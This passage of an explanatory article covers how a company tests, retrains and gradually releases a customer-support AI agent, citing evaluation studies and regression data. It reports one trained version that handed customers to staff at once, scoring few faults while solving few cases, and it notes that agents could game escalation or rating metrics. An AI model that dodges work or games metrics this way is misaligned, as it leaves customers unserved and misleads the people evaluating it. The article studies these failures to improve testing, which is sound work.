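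The next step is to find the cause of the failure. Keeta's order tool had also kept returning the wrong order, so retraining the model might only teach it to work around a broken tool. Engineers repair faults in tools and written instructions. If the fault is in the agent's model, the outside model proposes the smallest correction to the agent's first wrong decision, using only information available to the agent at the time, and a separate check verifies the correction.

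During training, a copy of the agent's model receives the diagnosis and the correction. The model being trained writes replies without them and learns to match the probability the copy assigns to each word in those replies. The last update used only 280 corrections.

### Three checks before release

A new version of the agent first attempts 559 simulated cases, which software generates from Keeta's current procedures. In one case, for example, the order might be marked as delivered while the customer insists that nothing came. As in τ²-Bench, a language model plays the customer, and the result depends on both the final order and refund records and the steps the agent took.

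The second check applies the inspection method to the decisions recorded in those simulations, to find faults that can occur even when the final result is correct. Jiang and colleagues average the percentage of cases passed and the percentage without a confirmed fault, and the new version's average must be at least as high as the current version's. The new version then serves part of the live traffic, where the researchers compare its customer ratings with GPT-5.4's over the same period. A person must also approve the release.

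| Version | Simulated cases passed | Cases with a confirmed fault | Live satisfaction compared with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 93.0% | 6.4% | −4.6 points |
| Update 1 | 93.1% | 4.4% | −8.0 |
| Update 2 | 94.6% | 4.7% | −4.9 |
| Update 3 | 95.3% | 4.5% | −3.1 |
| Update 4 | 95.2% | 4.1% | +0.3 |
| Update 5 | 94.1% | 2.0% | +1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.8% | 4.6% | |

Confirmed faults fell from about 36 cases to 11, compared with about 26 for GPT-5.4, but the model still passed fewer simulated cases than GPT-5.4. Replacing GPT-5.4 completely would cut the cost per order by 70.5%, not counting the cost of research and extra staff.

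Jiang and colleagues conclude that customer satisfaction reached parity with GPT-5.4. Few customers leave ratings, though, and the reported p-value of 0.47 implies a 95% interval from about 3 points worse to 6 points better. The offline score also didn't reliably predict live results, since it rose with the first update while the satisfaction gap widened from 4.6 to 8.0 points. The wider gap could be chance, but it shows why a good offline score can't replace a live comparison.

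Averaging the two offline scores can also hide a decline in one if the other improves. The fifth update failed about six more simulated cases than the fourth, but had 12 fewer confirmed faults. A company that worries most about wrong payments could set a separate minimum for those cases.

### When a handoff is the right answer

Keeta's main live measure is satisfaction. It monitors the share of conversations handed to staff only as a secondary signal, "since an appropriate handoff is a correct outcome".

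The escalation rate doesn't show whether an agent handed over the right requests. Suppose 150 of the online shop's next 1,000 requests need a person. One agent hands over exactly those 150. Another hands over only 75 of them and tries to settle the other 75 itself. It also hands over 75 simple refunds it could have dealt with. Both agents have an escalation rate of 15%. If the shop rewarded a lower rate, it would encourage agents to keep requests they should hand over.

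An agent can also avoid errors by handing every case to staff. Jiang and colleagues trained one version on the same corrections with a different method, and it began sending customers to staff in its first reply. Its fault rate was 1.9% because it made so few decisions, but it passed only 15.1% of the simulated cases.

A handoff doesn't excuse earlier mistakes either. The customer with the wrong order did reach staff, but only after several minutes of confusion.

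Jiang and colleagues don't report escalation rates for the live versions, which makes the satisfaction results harder to interpret. The ratings cover "agent-handled" conversations. If that excludes conversations handed to staff, a version could improve its ratings by handing off more of the difficult ones.

### Turning one escalated refund into evidence

CARE improves the model at work it already does, but the shop could use similar steps to decide whether its agent should take on a new kind of work. Suppose a customer paid $60 for a year of embroidery patterns and wants to cancel after five months. Subscriptions are outside the agent's envelope, so it passes the request to an employee, who refunds $35 for the remaining seven months.

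The shop first saves the conversation, the customer's records as they stood that day, every tool result, and the versions of the model and instructions. Running the conversation again later wouldn't recreate the case, because the subscription has since ended. *Chronicle* (2026) describes a replay method that avoids this problem by running new code at points the developer chooses and taking everything else from the recording. On six recorded failures, full replay gave identical results 20 times in a row.

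The shop then has to decide what the right answer is. The $35 might be an exception for a loyal customer, or a mistake. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models wrote tests for past software changes with faults planted in them. Between 8.4% and 16.9% of the faults ended up in the tests as correct behaviour, and most of those survived to the end of the project history studied. The shop could preserve its own mistakes in the same way if it treated every staff decision as right without checking.

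Next, the shop writes variants that change the facts. One customer paid a discounted price, another has already downloaded all the patterns, and a third is owed $140, a case that must still go to staff. Rewording the original request is much less useful, because the right answer stays the same.

One approved case is very weak evidence, because the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still 95%. Sixty clean results would lower the bound to about 5%, but variants of one conversation aren't independent tests, so the shop also needs requests from other customers.

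Whoever writes the new instructions should not see most of the test cases. Suppose a developer uses 20 cases to write the instructions and revises them until the agent passes all 20. The agent then passes 51 of 60 fresh cases, or 85%. Combining the two sets gives 89%, which is too high because the developer fitted the instructions to the first 20 cases. If the developer then studies the nine failures and revises the instructions again, those 60 cases are no longer fresh.

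Keeta keeps the failures it uses for training separate from its test cases, but its test scores can still be somewhat overstated. Jiang and colleagues trained four candidates for the fifth update, compared them on the same 559 cases, and released the one with the highest score. The highest of four scores is usually partly due to chance, so the released candidate would probably score slightly lower on new cases.

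The shop must also retest work the agent could already do. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) pairs each set of failures with a set of cases that previously passed. Datadog, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, learned that it needed such retesting when it gave its investigation agent an extra piece of information. The change worked in a handful of tests but brought in irrelevant data and made unrelated investigations worse.

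### Releasing the new ability in stages

Once the agent passes, it could start by suggesting subscription refunds without issuing them. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) describes such a stage, in which staff accept or correct each proposed action, and each decision becomes a labelled example. If 1% of the shop's 10,000 monthly requests concern subscriptions, this produces about 100 examples a month. Staff may go along with a wrong suggestion, so for some requests they should decide before they see the agent's answer.

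The agent could then handle a small share of these requests alone. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) recommends giving a new version 1–5% of traffic while watching errors, escalations and customer satisfaction. For subscriptions, 5% would be only five requests a month, enough to reveal an obvious fault but far too few to estimate the failure rate. The shop would learn more by letting the agent act on a larger share and checking every result for a while.

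If the results stay good, the shop can update the agent's authorization profile to allow subscription refunds within set limits, and stop reviewing each one. The evidence covers only the kinds of subscription the shop tested, so a refund request for a family plan, for example, would still go to staff.

### Changes that void earlier evidence

*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) recommends retesting after any change to the model, the instructions, the tools or the information the agent draws on. For the shop, this might mean:

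| What changes | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| The language model | All of them, including handoffs and the format of tool calls |
| The instructions | All of them if possible; otherwise the cases the new wording affects and a sample of the rest |
| A tool | Every case that uses it, including errors, spending limits and combinations with other tools |
| The refund policy | Cases whose right answer changes, once someone has updated the answers, and similar cases whose answer should stay the same |
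| The customers or products | New cases from recent conversations |

A newer model can make an agent worse. In *AgentSPEX* (2026), one programming agent's score on a standard benchmark fell from 78.0% to 71.2% when the agent moved from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6, while a simpler agent lost only 1.2 points. An upgrade can also raise average accuracy and still break individual cases. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no single signal that reliably predicts which cases will break, which is a good reason to repeat the whole test suite. If that costs too much, *CASPER* (2026) offers a way to decide from the agent's logs which groups of tests to run first.

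Small edits to the instructions can matter just as much. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) added general rules to a prompt for answering questions from documents. One small, older model then passed 9 of 30 tests, down from 26.

When a policy changes, an agent that correctly follows the new rules will fail tests written for the old ones. Keeta generates a new simulation test whenever its procedures change. But the live agent receives the new procedures at once, and Jiang and colleagues haven't measured how well it follows them, so some of its work after a change is untested.

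*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an agent whenever its provider releases a new model version, until the agent passes new tests. If the provider still offers the old model, the shop can avoid the interruption by using that model until the tests are done. Neither approach helps with unannounced changes.

*Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) gives an idea of how common unexplained changes might be. It analyzes 2,611 recorded job interviews conducted by an AI agent. The agent's largest single improvement came in late May, seven weeks after the last recorded release. Possible causes include an unrecorded change by the company, an unannounced update by the model's provider, and a different mix of applicants.

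Zhang and Esposito estimate that after about five weeks without new tests, the company could no longer tell whether the agent had changed as much as it did after its biggest release. The 95% interval runs from one week to 21 weeks, which is too wide to treat five weeks as a general limit. Still, the estimate suggests that a company should retest on a schedule as well as after known changes.

The results also show that averages can hide serious failures. After the April release, the agent's overall quality score rose, but its rate of critical failures went up by 4.7 percentage points. A recording fault may explain part of this increase. The last batch had no critical failures, but it contained only 35 interviews, so the true rate could still be as high as about 8%. When a stricter reviewer joined, the raw scores stopped rising even though the agent was improving.

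### How many developers test after release

*Evaluation-Driven Development of LLM Agents* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 134 academic sources on evaluation and found that 125 (93%) dealt only with testing before deployment. Of 27 tools and frameworks from outside academic research, 12 (44%) did the same. Most of the sources come from a search in June 2024, before most of today's agents existed, and they show what people wrote about, which may differ from what companies did.

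More recent figures come from LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, a survey of 1,340 people in November and December 2025. About 52% said their organisation ran offline tests, and 37% said it evaluated agents in live use. Among those with agents in production, 45% evaluated them in live use and 23% did no evaluation at all. LangChain sells tools for testing agents, and 63% of respondents worked in technology, so other industries may well test their agents less.

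Companies also seem unsure what their test results mean. In *AlphaEval* (2026), 63% of 27 companies with AI products had low confidence that model updates improved those products.

### Failures that appear too late

Learning from live conversations works best for common failures that do little damage. If the agent looks up the wrong order 50 times a month, the shop will soon have plenty of examples to learn from, and staff can correct most of the mistakes.

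Suppose instead that a new version discloses another customer's address once in 20,000 conversations. A month's trial on 5% of the shop's traffic covers 500 conversations and has about a 2.5% chance of including such a case. The shop would need about 60,000 conversations, or six months of its full traffic, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. By then, the agent would have disclosed three addresses on average, and the shop could not undo those disclosures.

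Some failures may go unnoticed. For example, a customer who receives too large a refund is unlikely to complain and may give the agent five stars. Keeta's inspection could find such cases, but it counts only confirmed faults, so the true number may be higher. Jiang and colleagues haven't yet published a comparison with human judgments across the agent's languages.

Simulation can help here because a tester can create a dangerous situation on purpose, such as two customers with the same name, and repeat it hundreds of times. But somebody has to think of the situation first. The shop still needs the technical limits in its authorization profile to guard against the most serious failures. One such limit is a lookup tool that returns only the verified customer's own orders and address.
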